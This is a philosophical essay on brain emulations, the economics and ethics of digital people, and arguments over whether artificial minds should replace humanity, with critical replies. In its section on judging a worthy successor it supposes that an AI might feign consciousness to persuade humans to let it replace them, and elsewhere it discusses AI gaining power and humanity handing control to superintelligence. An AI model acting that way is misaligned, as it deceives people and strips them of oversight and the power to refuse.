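In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson tried to work out what a society of digital people, whom he calls "ems" (short for emulations), would be like. In his scenario, someone trains an em to do a job and then copies it a million times. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson concludes that competition would drive wages down to nearly the full cost of the hardware that an em runs on. Thomas Malthus likewise argued in 1798 that human wages fall to subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Economic output has since grown faster than the human population, but copying an em would take far less time than raising a child.

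Suppose a human lawyer earns $50 an hour and it costs $5 an hour to run a copy who is just as good. (Today's estimates for a real emulation run to tens of thousands of dollars an hour.)

| Hourly wage | Left after paying for the computer | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $45 | Copies flood in, because each makes a large profit |
| $20 | $15 | More copies undercut the first ones |
| $6 | $1 | A few more copies are still worth starting |
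| $5 | $0 | Nobody gains by starting another |

This can happen without any copy being stupid or weak, because each would rather accept slightly less pay than lose the work. For an em with no savings, losing the work may mean that nobody runs her. Talent would not protect the copies either, because employers could copy the most talented lawyer as cheaply as any other. The human lawyer would also be competing at $5 an hour, so she would have to live on something other than her wages.

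The $5 covers only an hour of running. An em who works twelve hours a day and spends the other twelve sleeping, reading or seeing friends costs $120 a day to run, so she has to charge $10 for each hour she works. A rival whose host pauses her after every shift can charge about half as much. An employer could even save a well-rested em on Monday morning, then start a new copy from that save each day and delete the copy in the evening, so no copy would need a weekend off.

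Hanson says his result assumes that enough ems are willing to make copies and that ems have not organised to avoid competing with one another. A union, or a law against unlimited copying, could keep wages up. His reviewer at Bayesian Investor asked how close wages would be to subsistence, since the book mentions that ems have some ability to restrain competition. If wages were 50% above subsistence, the em in the example would earn $7.50 an hour and have $2.50 of it to spend as she liked, compared with five cents if they were 1% above.

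Competition from AI could make things worse. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that advanced AI might push pay below what a human worker needs to live on, and the same could happen to ems. An em would probably cost more to run than an AI that does the same work. If an AI did the lawyer's work for $1 an hour, an em who cost $5 an hour to run could not earn enough to cover her costs.

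Hanson expects employers to copy only a small, carefully chosen group of people. Everyone else who uploaded would have to pay for their own computing, which at $5 an hour comes to $43,800 a year. Covering that from investments that returned 4% would take about $1.1 million in savings. Returns could be far higher if the economy doubled every month, as Hanson estimates, but Caplan, in his review on Econlib (2016), would be amazed if brain emulations even doubled the present annual growth rate. So whether digital life went well for an ordinary person would depend more on the wealth she brought with her than on the pleasures it offered.

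### Whether such lives would be worth living

Hanson doesn't think ems would be miserable. In the passages Econlib quotes, he says that poor ems would work most of the time but need never suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain, illness or sudden death. Machines would do the dull work, so most jobs would be at least slightly interesting. Poverty would carry less shame than in a rich country because nearly everyone would be poor. Leisure could include excellent entertainment, and ems who could no longer compete might retire in comfort for as long as they liked. He also notes that nearly all humans lived near subsistence until the last few centuries.

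Caplan objected that a middle-class parent would feel worse on hearing that her child would be as poor as most people in history. Hanson replied that he was reminding readers of a relevant fact, not telling them not to worry, and that it was not his job to make them like the age of em. In another Econlib post (2016), Caplan accused him of praising the em world and then falling back on neutral description whenever someone challenged the praise.

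Their more important dispute is about punishment. An em needn't suffer pain or hunger, but an employer who controlled her computer could make her suffer either. Hanson thinks employers would seldom bother, since they hardly ever use pain in advanced industrial jobs today. Caplan replies that employers avoid it today because free workers would quit. He cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit and were motivated very well by fear of execution.

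Caplan's argument seems stronger. Modern employers treat workers decently partly because of laws and partly because workers can leave, and Hanson assumes both. When a reader suggested that humans would simply control the ems, Hanson replied that shareholders own public companies yet often have little control over them. But someone who owned an em could replace it with a copy saved before it became stubborn, which shareholders can't do with a chief executive.

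Caplan also argues that employers would choose the most docile people to copy, "humble workaholics" with little private life. Such ems might be content, as people who love their jobs are now, but that would be little evidence of how someone with other interests would fare. *Scientific American's Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* suggests that differences in mental hardware might also give uploads less pleasant emotions than ours.

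Over many generations of copying, competition could remove interests such as music as well as leisure. An emulated person, or em, who spends a tenth of her income on music can afford fewer copies of herself than one who doesn't care for it. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom feared that unchecked evolution would gradually eliminate every form of being we care about while producing ever more complex and intelligent organisation. He argued that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this.

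### The first emulations

A more immediate danger for the first people to upload is that early scans might be flawed and produce brain-damaged emulations, as Anders Sandberg, the forecaster of brain emulation, told Live Science for *Uploading the Mind*. He said we would have a duty to look after these emulations, and that an emulation's suffering is as bad as a human's. He also examined the danger in *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014).

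Engineers normally improve a program by running it, finding faults and discarding the faulty version, but a faulty emulation might be a confused or terrified person. BioEdge quotes Sandberg's argument that if it would be wrong to let a human patient in that condition die, it would be wrong to switch off the emulation too. Researchers could end up with many "patients" who needed a lot of computing, had no realistic hope of a cure and contributed nothing to better methods. Researchers might store these patients until someone could repair them, but Sandberg was unsure whether that would be permissible. A stored patient would feel no pain, but she would have no life unless someone woke her.

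A damaged emulation might scream or say that something was wrong. It might also be too damaged to say anything, or show no distress because the fault was in the part of the model that controls speech. Emulated mice, which would probably come first, couldn't describe their symptoms. Sandberg proposes treating a virtual animal as we would treat the living one, so an emulated mouse would get pain relief in any experiment where a real mouse would.

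Copying increases the harm. If a laboratory ran 1,000 copies of one damaged scan at once to find the fault quickly, and each copy was in pain for an hour, the copies would suffer 1,000 hours of pain in total. Later uploads would benefit from the repairs, so people who can wait have another reason to do so.

### What protections digital people would need

Gizmodo's account of Sandberg's work lists dangers for emulations: unauthorised copying, instant erasure, editing, a lack of privacy, and disputes over who owns a brain scan. Laws could forbid most of these abuses, but they would be unusually easy to get around because emulations are software.

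| Protection | What it would secure | How a host could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| A right to run | Nobody may switch her off because she is poor or inconvenient | Run her for one second a year |
| A minimum speed | She can keep up with her family and her work | Meet the required average by running her fast while everyone she knows is asleep |
| Limits on copying | Wages stay up, and nobody creates people without means to live | Make the copies abroad, or delete them before an inspection |
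| Consent to editing | Her character changes only if she agrees | Try requests on copies of her until one works |
| Control of her own scan | Nobody can secretly own a version of her | Steal the file, which leaves the original untouched |
| A right to end her life | She can leave a life she no longer wants | Keep a backup and start it later |

Consent is probably the weakest of these. A company that wanted a worker to accept an edit could start 1,000 copies of her, ask each in a different way, and note which wording persuaded the most. It could then delete the copies and use that wording to ask her. She would hear only that one request, and nobody would force her to agree. Advertisers also test their messages, but they can't test them on copies of the person they want to persuade. A rule requiring consent would therefore also need a strict rule about copying.

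A limit on copying would protect wages the most, since the lawyers' pay fell from $50 to $5 only because anyone could make more of them. The limit would have to cover nearly every country, or the work would move to those without one. Legislators would also have to decide what a copy is owed. According to Live Science, Sandberg has asked whether copies should start with equal shares of the original's property. If a woman with $1 million split it equally among 1,000 copies of herself, each would get $1,000, enough to run for 200 hours, or a little over eight days.

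Someone would have to check that hosts obeyed the rules. An inspector could count computers and read electricity bills, but would have to look inside a program to find out whether it was a person and whether she was well, and that would breach the privacy that another rule protected. The digital person could report abuse only if the host let her send messages. *Sims and Vulnerability* argues that the vulnerability of emulated minds depends more on how we design institutions than on individual ethics. That seems right, because a kind host may go bankrupt and sell the computers to an unkind one.

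Digital people might be better off if they owned their hardware together, spread it across several countries, and could move to another host at short notice. Even then, a person who uploaded under a good government would have to trust every later government too. A copy of her might also sit on a forgotten disk for 200 years and be found by someone who had never promised to treat her well.

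## The argument that better beings should replace us

Even if digital life turned out to be excellent, and the companies that ran digital people treated them well, it wouldn't follow that those people should be uploads of us. Engineers might be able to design new minds that enjoyed such a life more than any upload could and cost less to run. The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that once such minds are possible, humanity should bring about its own extinction to make room for them.

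### Shiller's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness, love and creativity.
2. It will be comparatively easy to make them without our vices.
3. So we will be able to create beings who live much better lives than humans do, and who need fewer resources to do it.
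4. If we can make future lives much better without giving up much ourselves, we should, even if different beings exist as a result.
5. Humanity could die out gradually, at a comparatively low cost to the people alive at the time.
6. So we should let humanity die out, and spend the resources on artificial beings.

Shiller takes the first two steps for granted. He thinks our vices are avoidable because evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they made them happy. We inherited ageing, cruelty, bias and desires that nothing can satisfy, and designers starting afresh could leave these out. That may be harder than it looked in 2017, because many of today's AI systems learn from human writing, which is full of cruelty and bias.

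The extinction Shiller proposes would be gradual. Shiller rules out forcing replacement on people who don't want it, and nobody would have to kill themselves. People would have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation would have fewer children than the last. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before. Starting from 8 billion people, about 8 million would be left after ten generations, and humanity would end after about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. The last humans needn't be lonely, because they would have the company of their artificial descendants.

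Shiller wouldn't stop anyone from having biological children. He also leaves open whether refusing to die out would be wrong, and claims only that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" to do.

Shiller supports the argument with a parallel from medical ethics. The philosopher Julian Savulescu holds that prospective parents should choose, out of the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. Savulescu was writing about medical choices in ordinary reproduction, such as avoiding a harmful trait, but Shiller sees no reason why it should matter that the child with the best prospects is made of silicon. However, parents who choose between embryos get a child of their own either way, and a couple could accept Savulescu's advice while denying that an artificial mind is one of the children they could have.

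### From not harming the future to improving it

Shiller calls step 4 the Future Beneficence Principle. He derives it from a weaker principle that many people already accept, that we shouldn't make ourselves better off if future generations would lose far more than we gain, even if our choice changes who will exist.

The nonidentity problem is why both principles mention who will exist. Parfit's example of the community that uses up its resources illustrates this problem. Suppose a country is deciding whether to burn its coal. If it does, a woman called Ana will be alive in 200 years, with a well-being of 40. If it doesn't, Ana will never exist, and a man called Ben will be alive instead, with a well-being of 70. Burning the coal leaves nobody worse off, yet most people think it would be wrong, and philosophers disagree about how to explain why.

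Without choosing an explanation, Shiller asks whether someone who thinks burning the coal is wrong can consistently deny that we should make sacrifices to improve the future.

One could deny it by saying that burning coal does harm, whereas declining to make a sacrifice merely allows future lives to be worse. Shiller thinks this distinction is suspect. He says much of its appeal comes from the difference between intending a result and merely foreseeing it, and neither principle mentions intentions.

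Another way is to say we must not lower people's well-being but needn't raise it. Shiller replies that burning the coal doesn't lower anybody's well-being, since Ana has 40 and could never have had 70. A rule against lowering well-being can therefore only forbid choosing a future with less of it when we could have one with more, and that rule also requires us to choose the better future. He adds that most large policies do some good and harm in the distant future. If we had to count the harm but not the good, we could hardly adopt any of them.

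His reply about lowering well-being is persuasive if burning the coal is wrong because the other future would have been better. But another explanation is that we owe future people a decent life. If a decent life starts at 50, burning the coal is wrong because it leaves Ana with 40, while a future of humans at 60 is good enough, and we have no duty to replace them with beings at 90. This view can't explain what would be wrong with a policy that gave future people 55 when they could have had 90. Anyone who is confident that engineering our own extinction would be a mistake may be willing to accept that limitation.

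### Ten billion humans or a hundred billion artificial beings

Suppose the same resources could support either 10 billion humans with a well-being of 60 each or 100 billion artificial beings with a well-being of 90 each. The simplest impersonal view, the total view, adds up everyone's well-being. Another, the average view, divides that total by the number of individuals. The table includes three variations that show how the two views can disagree.

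| Who exists | Total well-being | Average well-being |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion humans at 60 | 600 billion | 60 |
| 100 billion artificial beings at 90 | 9,000 billion | 90 |
| 100 billion artificial beings at 7 | 700 billion | 7 |
| 1 billion artificial beings at 95 | 95 billion | 95 |
| 10 billion humans at 60 and 100 billion artificial beings at 90 | 9,600 billion | about 87 |

On the total view, replacement is 15 times as good as keeping the humans. Most of that comes from the number of artificial beings rather than the quality of their lives, so replacement would still be better even if their well-being were only 7. Shiller argues for successors who are better off than we are, but the total view also supports replacing us with successors who are much worse off, which is a version of the repugnant conclusion.

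The average view also favours replacement, because 90 is more than 60, and it avoids the repugnant conclusion. But it implies that 1 billion beings at 95, or even a single being at 95, would be better than 100 billion at 90. In the last row, there are enough resources for everybody, so humans take nothing from the artificial beings. The total view then favours keeping the humans, because their lives add 600 billion to the total. The average view has the harsh implication that a world without them would be better, because they lower the average. So the case for human extinction depends on scarcity under the total view but not under the average view.

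The conclusion is different on a person-affecting view. This view leaves out the artificial beings and, if humanity dies out gradually, most of the 10 billion humans in the comparison, since they will never be born. That leaves only the people alive now. Suppose giving up children and grandchildren would lower the well-being of each of these 8 billion people by 5 points. Replacement would then reduce their total well-being by 40 billion points and benefit none of them, so it would be worse. But if people didn't mind, or liked their artificial children better, there would be no person-affecting objection to replacement.

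All of this assumes that the successors are conscious, but on the total view even a small chance of consciousness can be enough. If there were only a one-in-ten chance that the 100 billion artificial beings felt anything, their expected total would be 900 billion, more than the 600 billion that humans would certainly have. Someone who follows the total view would therefore replace humanity with machines that probably have no experiences. Many people would take this as evidence against the total view, or at least against using it to make gambles of this size.

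### Where a sceptic can resist

One of the three objections Shiller considers is that our imperfections make our lives better, since a life in which everything came easily might be happy but meaningless. He agrees that obstacles can improve a life, but thinks it would be an extraordinary coincidence if evolution had given us exactly the right amount of misery. We don't teach our children to manage money badly so that they will value financial stability more later. And if some imperfections are good for people, designers could include only those.

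One objection is that humans, like gorillas and blue whales, add to the world's diversity. Shiller answers that designers could create beings far more varied than humans, who mostly want similar things, and that people have destroyed much of the diversity in nature. He also doubts that it is fair to create worse-off beings for the sake of variety, but accepts that a few humans could remain if their presence were valuable in itself.

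The remaining objection is that we could use medicine and genetics to perfect humans instead of replacing them. Shiller thinks it will probably be easier to build new minds, because our bodies did not evolve to be easy to repair. Our personalities come from complicated interactions between genes and environment, so fixing one trait might create problems elsewhere. Even perfected humans would need food, land and space.

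At the end of the paper, Shiller says that readers who find the conclusion absurd may treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions, and names three places where they might resist:

- **Artificial minds.** Perhaps we can't create them, or could never know that we had. Shiller calls this reasonable but precarious, because advances in science could remove the doubt and leave the moral question where it was.
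- **Human value.** Perhaps humans have some value that artificial beings couldn't have. Shiller can't see what it would be, apart from naturalness, and thinks it arbitrary to give naturalness so much importance.
- **Future generations.** Perhaps we owe them very little. He considers this an extreme view with few supporters.

A less extreme version of the last option is that we owe future generations a decent life, but not the best possible one. People who hold this view can condemn serious damage to the climate and still have children.

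Step 5, which requires the harm to present people to be small compared with the benefits, is also vulnerable. Shiller has to weigh the happiness of beings who might never exist against the losses of people who already do, and people who hold person-affecting views deny that we can do this. If we can, nearly any harm would look small next to 9,000 billion points.

### Why the argument favours new minds over uploaded ones

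Many enthusiasts for uploading say that a digital civilisation could hold far more happiness than a biological one. Shiller's argument shows that this claim gives little support for uploading. If the goal is as much well-being as possible, there is probably a better use for the computers than running former humans.

Shiller's reply about perfecting humans concerned medicine and genetics, but it applies to uploads too. An upload starts with a human psychology, including jealousy and fear of death. Engineers could edit these out, but making the upload as happy as a mind designed for happiness might leave little of the original person.

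Uploads would also need a lot of computing power. According to djbinder's LessWrong memo on emulation, the 20,000 chips needed to run one person could run at least 1,250 copies of a leading AI model. Nobody knows whether such a model has any well-being or how much computing a happy artificial mind would need. But suppose an artificial being with a well-being of 90 needed no more computing than one of these copies. The chips could then support either one upload with a well-being of 80 or 1,250 artificial beings with a total well-being of 112,500. On the total view, choosing the upload would waste more than 99.9% of the well-being the chips could support.

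The best remaining impersonal reason to consider uploads is probably that an emulation would be organised like a human brain, which we know can be conscious, while an artificial mind might have a completely different design. Suppose an upload has a 70% chance of being conscious. On the total view, this advantage is enough to make the upload the better choice only if the artificial beings' chance of being conscious is below about 0.05%. On the average view, the number of beings doesn't matter, and if we count a world without experiences as zero, the upload is the better choice whenever the artificial beings' chance is below about 62%.

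But that is only a reason to upload some people. On impersonal views, it would be better to copy a few unusually happy people and leave out most of us, since a copy of a cheerful person adds more well-being than an upload of a gloomy one.

Another reason is political. If Shiller is right that nobody may force replacement on people, humanity can refuse it. Most people might reject a future without them but accept one in which they could live as uploads, so a transition might be the only route to a large digital civilisation that people would agree to. Even so, uploading would be a concession made to win their agreement, and on an impersonal view it should be as small as possible.

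The main reason to upload you in particular is that you would benefit from it. Enthusiasts often seem to have this in mind. Altman said in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded, and two years later signed up with the start-up Nectome to have it digitised when he dies, according to Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*. There is nothing wrong with wanting to live, but an artificial being who lives happily after your death doesn't satisfy that wish.

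### Successionism as a movement

Shiller presented his argument as speculative, but some people in the technology industry now hold similar views. In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences about creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to replace humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, along with members of think tanks that influence US AI policy.

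Faggella told the audience to imagine consciousness as a flame, with humanity as the torch that carries it for now. If AI could carry the flame further, and have experiences better than any we can imagine, he thinks we should consider letting it. In John Koetsier's interview *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, Faggella spoke of simulating "a trillion years of vastly expansive post-human bliss". This resembles the total view, with a successor's capacity for bliss in place of Shiller's happier population.

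The attendees wanted different things. Over drinks after the talk, a biologist told Vox's reporter that AI should work out how to merge with humans, though only a select group would make it through. A researcher from a major AI company said he would accept it if no humans survived, because the human spirit would in some sense live on in AI systems that had learned from human text. If those systems had no experiences, though, they would preserve the human spirit only in the way that books do when nobody reads them.

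Vox calls successionism highly influential, but that is hard to judge from this evidence. The reporter could name only the keynote speakers, so readers can't tell how senior the people from the AI companies were. Those who attended didn't necessarily agree with successionism, either. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the same audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella replied that Carson was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

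Vox also points to effective accelerationism, a movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022 to speed up AI development. Verdon has written that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has listed its thinkers among his "patron saints". However, an investor can want faster progress without wanting humanity to end, so the movement's popularity doesn't measure support for replacement.

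People now use the phrase "worthy successor" loosely. Faggella has devoted at least 26 episodes of his podcast, *The Trajectory*, to the subject, and some of his guests mean something much milder by it. In *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the successor as a wiser civilisation in which AI helps people think more clearly and doesn't replace them.

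Each side has a theory of why the other is mistaken. Shiller compares attachment to our own species with bias in favour of our own sex or race. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, by Kulveit, argues that the risks of AI are painful to think about, so people are drawn to ideologies that present replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Both theories may be partly true, but people can hold a correct belief for a bad reason, so neither theory establishes whether replacement would be good.

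### Inevitable, permissible and good

Successionists often move between three claims: that AI will replace us whatever we do, that it would be permissible to let or help it do so, and that the result would be good. These claims need different evidence, and someone could accept any one while rejecting the others.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable. His argument has four premises: humanity has no unified government and no agreement about how to run the world; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates; they won't stop at the human level; and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

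The first part may matter less than it seems, because limiting AI would require only an agreement among the countries and companies able to build the most advanced systems, not a world government. The essay *Keep the Future Human* calls the supposed inevitability of superintelligence "a choice masquerading as fate" and proposes hard global limits that would keep AI's general capability at roughly the human level. Each party could gain by cheating, which would make such an agreement difficult, but not necessarily impossible, to reach and enforce.

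The last part also needs more support. The cleverest people don't run most countries. The gap between superintelligence and humans might be more like the gap between humans and chimpanzees, though, and chimpanzees have lost control of their future but still exist. Even if AI gained most of the world's power, humans wouldn't necessarily die out. And because Sutton's conclusion includes augmented humans, a transition could satisfy it as well as a replacement could.

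Being inevitable wouldn't make replacement good, just as it doesn't make the death of the Sun good. If replacement were inevitable, there would also be little point in urging people to bring it about. At most, we would have a reason to influence what kind of AI came after us.

It can also be wrong to bring about a good outcome. If the figures in the comparison represent well-being per year, each year in which 10 billion humans keep the resources lowers total well-being by 8,400 billion points. On the total view alone, it would therefore be better to get rid of the humans immediately, even by killing them. Shiller's ban on force needs another basis, such as a belief that people have rights. A successionist who grants that people have rights that a better total can't override needs to show why a few companies may build a successor that everyone else would have to live with.

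Conversely, it might be permissible for each couple to have an artificial child, because reproduction is their own business, even if the world would be worse if every couple did.

Vox's writer makes a more basic objection to the claim that replacement would be good, arguing that value is always value to someone and that humans are valuable to humans. This is a fair reply to anyone who talks about cosmic value as if it didn't have to be value to anyone. It works less well against Shiller, since the lives of his artificial beings would matter to them too.

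### How anyone could tell that a successor was worthy

A successor worthy in Shiller's sense would have to be conscious and live well, and its descendants would have to go on living well after humans had gone. We couldn't learn whether it was conscious just by talking to it. An upload would say it was conscious whether or not it was, and so might an AI that had learned to talk from human writing. An AI would also have an incentive to appear conscious if that would lead us to let it replace us.

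Even if we knew the artificial beings were conscious, we would have to measure their well-being. Their score of 90 in the worked comparison was only an assumption, and there is no agreed way to compare the happiness of two very different kinds of mind. If their true score were 5, the total for 100 billion of them would be 500 billion, and replacing humans would be a mistake even on the total view.

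Judging its values would be harder still. One test is whether the AI cares about what we care about, such as kindness and knowledge, but many successionists reject it because they expect a worthy successor to discover values beyond our own. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, sets out a related argument for handing important decisions to AIs that reflect on ethics and revise their values. According to this argument, if AI locked in something close to present human values, the world would probably miss out on nearly all the good it could contain. The essay also discusses the worry that the moral truths such AIs discovered would seem alien to us. If they did, we would have trouble telling a moral discovery from a mistake. Children can't check adults' reasons either, but we would be deciding whether the AI should replace us.

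Replacement is also irreversible, so even a committed successionist has good reason to wait. Suppose the successors would flourish for a million years if all went well. Postponing replacement by a century would sacrifice at most 0.01% of the benefit. On the total view, the delay would be worthwhile if research during that century raised our chance of choosing a good successor by more than about 0.01 percentage points. If waiting also carried a 1% risk of a disaster that wiped out both humans and AI, the research would have to improve our chances by up to about one percentage point, which still seems achievable for a subject we understand so badly.

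Humans can wait only if they keep the power to refuse. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (November 2026) reported that executives at other companies were attacking a view said to be common inside Anthropic, that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

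Handing over control is different from replacement, because people could live long and comfortable lives under an AI government. But once humanity had given up control, it could no longer decide whether to be replaced. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies don't want a handover but have no better plan. The only better option he knows of is not to build superintelligence. If he is right, then once superintelligence exists, AI would decide whether it was a worthy successor to humanity.

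## What would be lost if biological humanity ended

Shiller argues that artificial beings might have better lives than humans, and that they should therefore get the resources. Someone can agree that their lives might be better and still want humanity to continue. Most parents don't think their daughter is the best possible child, but they would refuse to exchange her for a better one. The philosophers G. A. Cohen, Bernard Williams and Samuel Scheffler each gave a reason for keeping humanity, or valuable things in general, that doesn't depend on humans being the best possible beings. None of them was writing about uploading, so it is a further question whether their reasons count against humans becoming digital or only against replacing humans.

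### Keeping a valuable thing when a better one is available

Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends the bias towards existing valuable things that Davies applied to couples. Cohen was a socialist, and his conservatism is about value rather than party politics. Applied to humanity, the argument goes:

1. If a particular thing is valuable, we have a reason to keep that very thing, beyond any reason to have as much value in the world as possible.
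2. Humanity is a particular valuable thing.
3. So we have a reason to keep humanity even if beings with better lives could replace it.

The first premise fits how people treat much of what they value. If a curator could scrape a good painting off its canvas and reuse the canvas for a slightly better one, most of us would want her to keep the original. Someone who saw no reason to hesitate would be treating the painting as a mere container for value.

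Cohen's bias toward existing things has limits, however. As Bader explains it in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains the essay, we should replace an existing thing only when the gain in value is greater than the extra weight the thing gets for already existing. If humanity is worth 100 and the extra weight is 30, a successor has to be worth more than 130.

Whether Cohen's bias blocks Shiller's argument depends on how we measure value. In the earlier comparison, 10 billion humans had a total well-being of 600 billion and their artificial successors had 9,000 billion. On the total view, the extra weight given to humanity would have to be at least 8,400 billion, or 14 times humanity's total well-being, to block the replacement. On the average view, well-being is 60 for humans and 90 for their successors, so an extra weight of 30 is enough. The bias can therefore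 protect us from successors who are somewhat better off than we are, but it offers little protection if we add up well-being across enormous populations.

Bader's main objection is that successors, once they exist, are existing valuable things too. Suppose they are worth 120, plus an extra 30 once they exist. Beforehand, replacing humanity would be a mistake, because 120 is less than humanity's 130. Afterwards, the world has gained 150 and lost 130, so any surviving humans should apparently be glad it happened. Suppose also that engineers could have made a different successor worth 140. That one would have justified replacing us, but if the inferior one already exists, it is now worth 150 and shouldn't be replaced by the better one. So if a company rushed out a successor that wasn't good enough to justify replacing us, Cohen's principle would still imply that everyone should keep it.

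Bader also considers existing things that are bad. If existing gives good things extra weight, it might also make bad things count as worse. Someone who valued human life at −10, and subtracted another 5 because it exists, would prefer a successor worth −12. Once that successor existed, it would count as −17, and a replacement worth −14 would look better. Each replacement would seem like progress, but the world would keep getting worse. This could matter in practice because some people favour replacing humanity on the grounds that humans are cruel and miserable.

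Bader concludes that treating existing things as having a status we must respect would be more promising than giving them extra value. On that view, the 9,000 billion doesn't settle anything, because respect isn't a quantity that a large enough total can outweigh. But we would then need another way to decide whether replacement could ever be justified.

It is also unclear what we would be conserving. Nearly everyone alive now will be dead in a century, whether the next generation is human or artificial. Bader points out that if something will be replaced whatever we do, and we can choose only its replacement, Cohen's bias seems to favour neither option. So the argument has to be about humanity as a whole, which can outlast its members as a college can survive for 600 years while its fellows come and go.

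That makes it unclear whether Cohen's argument opposes a transition. People who upload might continue humanity if it is a community with a shared history, much as a college can move to new buildings. But if humanity is a biological species, a full transition destroys it just as replacement does.

Other philosophers explain the pull of Cohen's examples differently. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, observes that people who judge acts by their results can explain many of these examples by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value. The old painting is then better overall than the prettier new one. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022) also argues that our judgments about Cohen's cases don't favour his view over more ordinary theories, although it describes a new case that does support his view for anyone who shares his attitude. If history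 counts in this way, an AI civilisation with no human past would lack a source of value that uploads could reasonably claim to share.

Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the reason on psychology. We become attached to things that are part of our lives, even fairly unremarkable ones, and losing them hurts. This is a strong reason not to impose replacement on people who love the human world, even if humanity isn't especially wonderful. It also counts against a transition to the extent that people are attached to their bodies, or to places they could then visit only in simulation. But it would weaken if attachments changed, since a generation that grew up with artificial siblings might feel little pain at being the last biological one.

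### Loyalty and the charge of speciesism

Critics call it speciesism to prefer humans just because they are human. The philosopher Peter Singer made the term famous in the 1970s while arguing for better treatment of animals, and Page applied the same idea to machines when he called Musk a speciesist. Critics compare speciesism to racism and sexism because it favours some individuals for the group they were born into, whatever they can feel or do.

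Williams answered this charge in his essay "The Human Prejudice" (2006). His argument is roughly:

1. The universe has no point of view, so nothing is important to the universe. Things are important to someone.
2. Human beings are important to us, and the fact that someone is human is often enough reason to help them.
3. That reason doesn't depend on a belief that humans are superior to everything else.
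4. So we may favour humans without first proving that they deserve it.

The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* give the example of a human trapped in a burning building. When we hear about them, we have a reason to act, and we don't ask how intelligent they are. Williams thought racism was different from this concern for humans, because racists who have to justify themselves usually resort to false claims about other people's intelligence or character.

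Williams also imagined wise, benevolent and fair-minded aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. Some humans might be so impressed by the aliens' reasoning that they offer to help. He thought the only question left to ask these humans would be "Which side are you on?"

Savulescu, whose advice to prospective parents Shiller borrowed, wrote a detailed reply to Williams. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) defends Williams against several of Savulescu's objections, including that Williams underestimates how similar speciesism is to racism and sexism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. Another is that Williams relies on internalism about reasons, the disputed view that you have a reason to do something only if it connects with what you already care about.

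The comparison with racism is the most damaging of these. A racist could drop his false claims and simply say that he is on the side of his own race. His position would then contain no factual mistake, but it would still be ugly. So loyalty to humans can't be acceptable just because it involves no false beliefs.

The objection that loyalty to humanity is arbitrary is weaker. It is also arbitrary, in a sense, that your children are yours, but you may still feed them before a stranger's children, as long as you don't rob the stranger to do it. If loyalty to humanity works the same way, it could justify wanting humans to continue and giving them priority when resources are short, but not tormenting digital minds for our convenience.

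*In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone, 2013) also sides with Williams and tries to explain why transhumanists, who favour using technology to enhance human beings, find his position so misguided. Part of the explanation may be that an appeal to loyalty is a poor argument to use on someone who doesn't feel it. Some people feel no closer to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to the AI systems of that time. If internalism is right, they may have no reason to prefer the humans, and even if it is wrong, Williams still has to give them one.

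Williams's argument at least makes it clear who is on our side if the threat is replacement by AI that was never human. Uploading would make that much less clear. If your sister uploads and still remembers your birthday and worries about your mother, loyalty to her as a person would still apply, but loyalty to her as a member of *Homo sapiens* probably would not. Williams considered the arrival of aliens, so he never had to say what we would owe relatives who had left the species.

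### Aliens who ask politely

In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill us and take Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams like ours, and they have better technology. Alexander bets that even Page would want humans to win. He then asks whether it was racist of Native Americans not to want English colonists to wipe them out, and answers that basic rights to life, liberty and property matter more than which side is superior.

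Alexander would be most willing to accept AI successors who didn't replace us by force. He would also want them to be conscious, to be distinct individuals rather than one hive mind, and to care about things like art, philosophy and science. He isn't confident that they would share these interests. Any AI with a goal has some use for physics, but music may be an accident of how human brains developed, and an AI trained ruthlessly for one purpose might have no use for it.

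Uploads could meet these conditions much more easily, because an accurate emulation would include the by-products. The exception is the condition about individuals, since uploads could copy themselves. Alexander doesn't expect humans to get there by merging with AI. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects human–AI mixtures in general to have a similar period of advantage, and thinks it will end before anyone can build them.

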